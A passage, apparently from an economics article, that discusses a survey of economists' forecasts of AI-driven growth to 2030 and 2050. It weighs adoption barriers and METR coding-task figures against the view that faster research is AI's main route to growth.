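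That forecast implies slow or limited adoption. Karger and colleagues cite 1.7 per cent as the typical long-run growth forecast. Growth of 3.5 per cent instead would make the economy about 55 per cent larger by 2050. With σ at 0.5, perfectly automating about a fifth of production costs would be enough to produce that gain without faster research. Yet in the scenario, machines could technically do most of the work in the economy by 2030. Economists who explained their forecasts mentioned slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and political conflict. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

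The survey closed before the rapid progress of autumn 2026. In its moderate scenario for 2030, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. METR's figure for public models in November 2026 was already 27 hours, or more than three working days. The economists may therefore have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, though their doubts about adoption still apply.

Faster research seems to be the wrong route to emphasise for growth up to 2030. Even if the pace of research doubled in 2027 and firms used every new idea at once, technology in 2030 would be only about 3 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Yet economists in the survey agreed that faster research was the way AI could add most to growth, and those who expected the fastest growth by 2030 often cited scientific breakthroughs.
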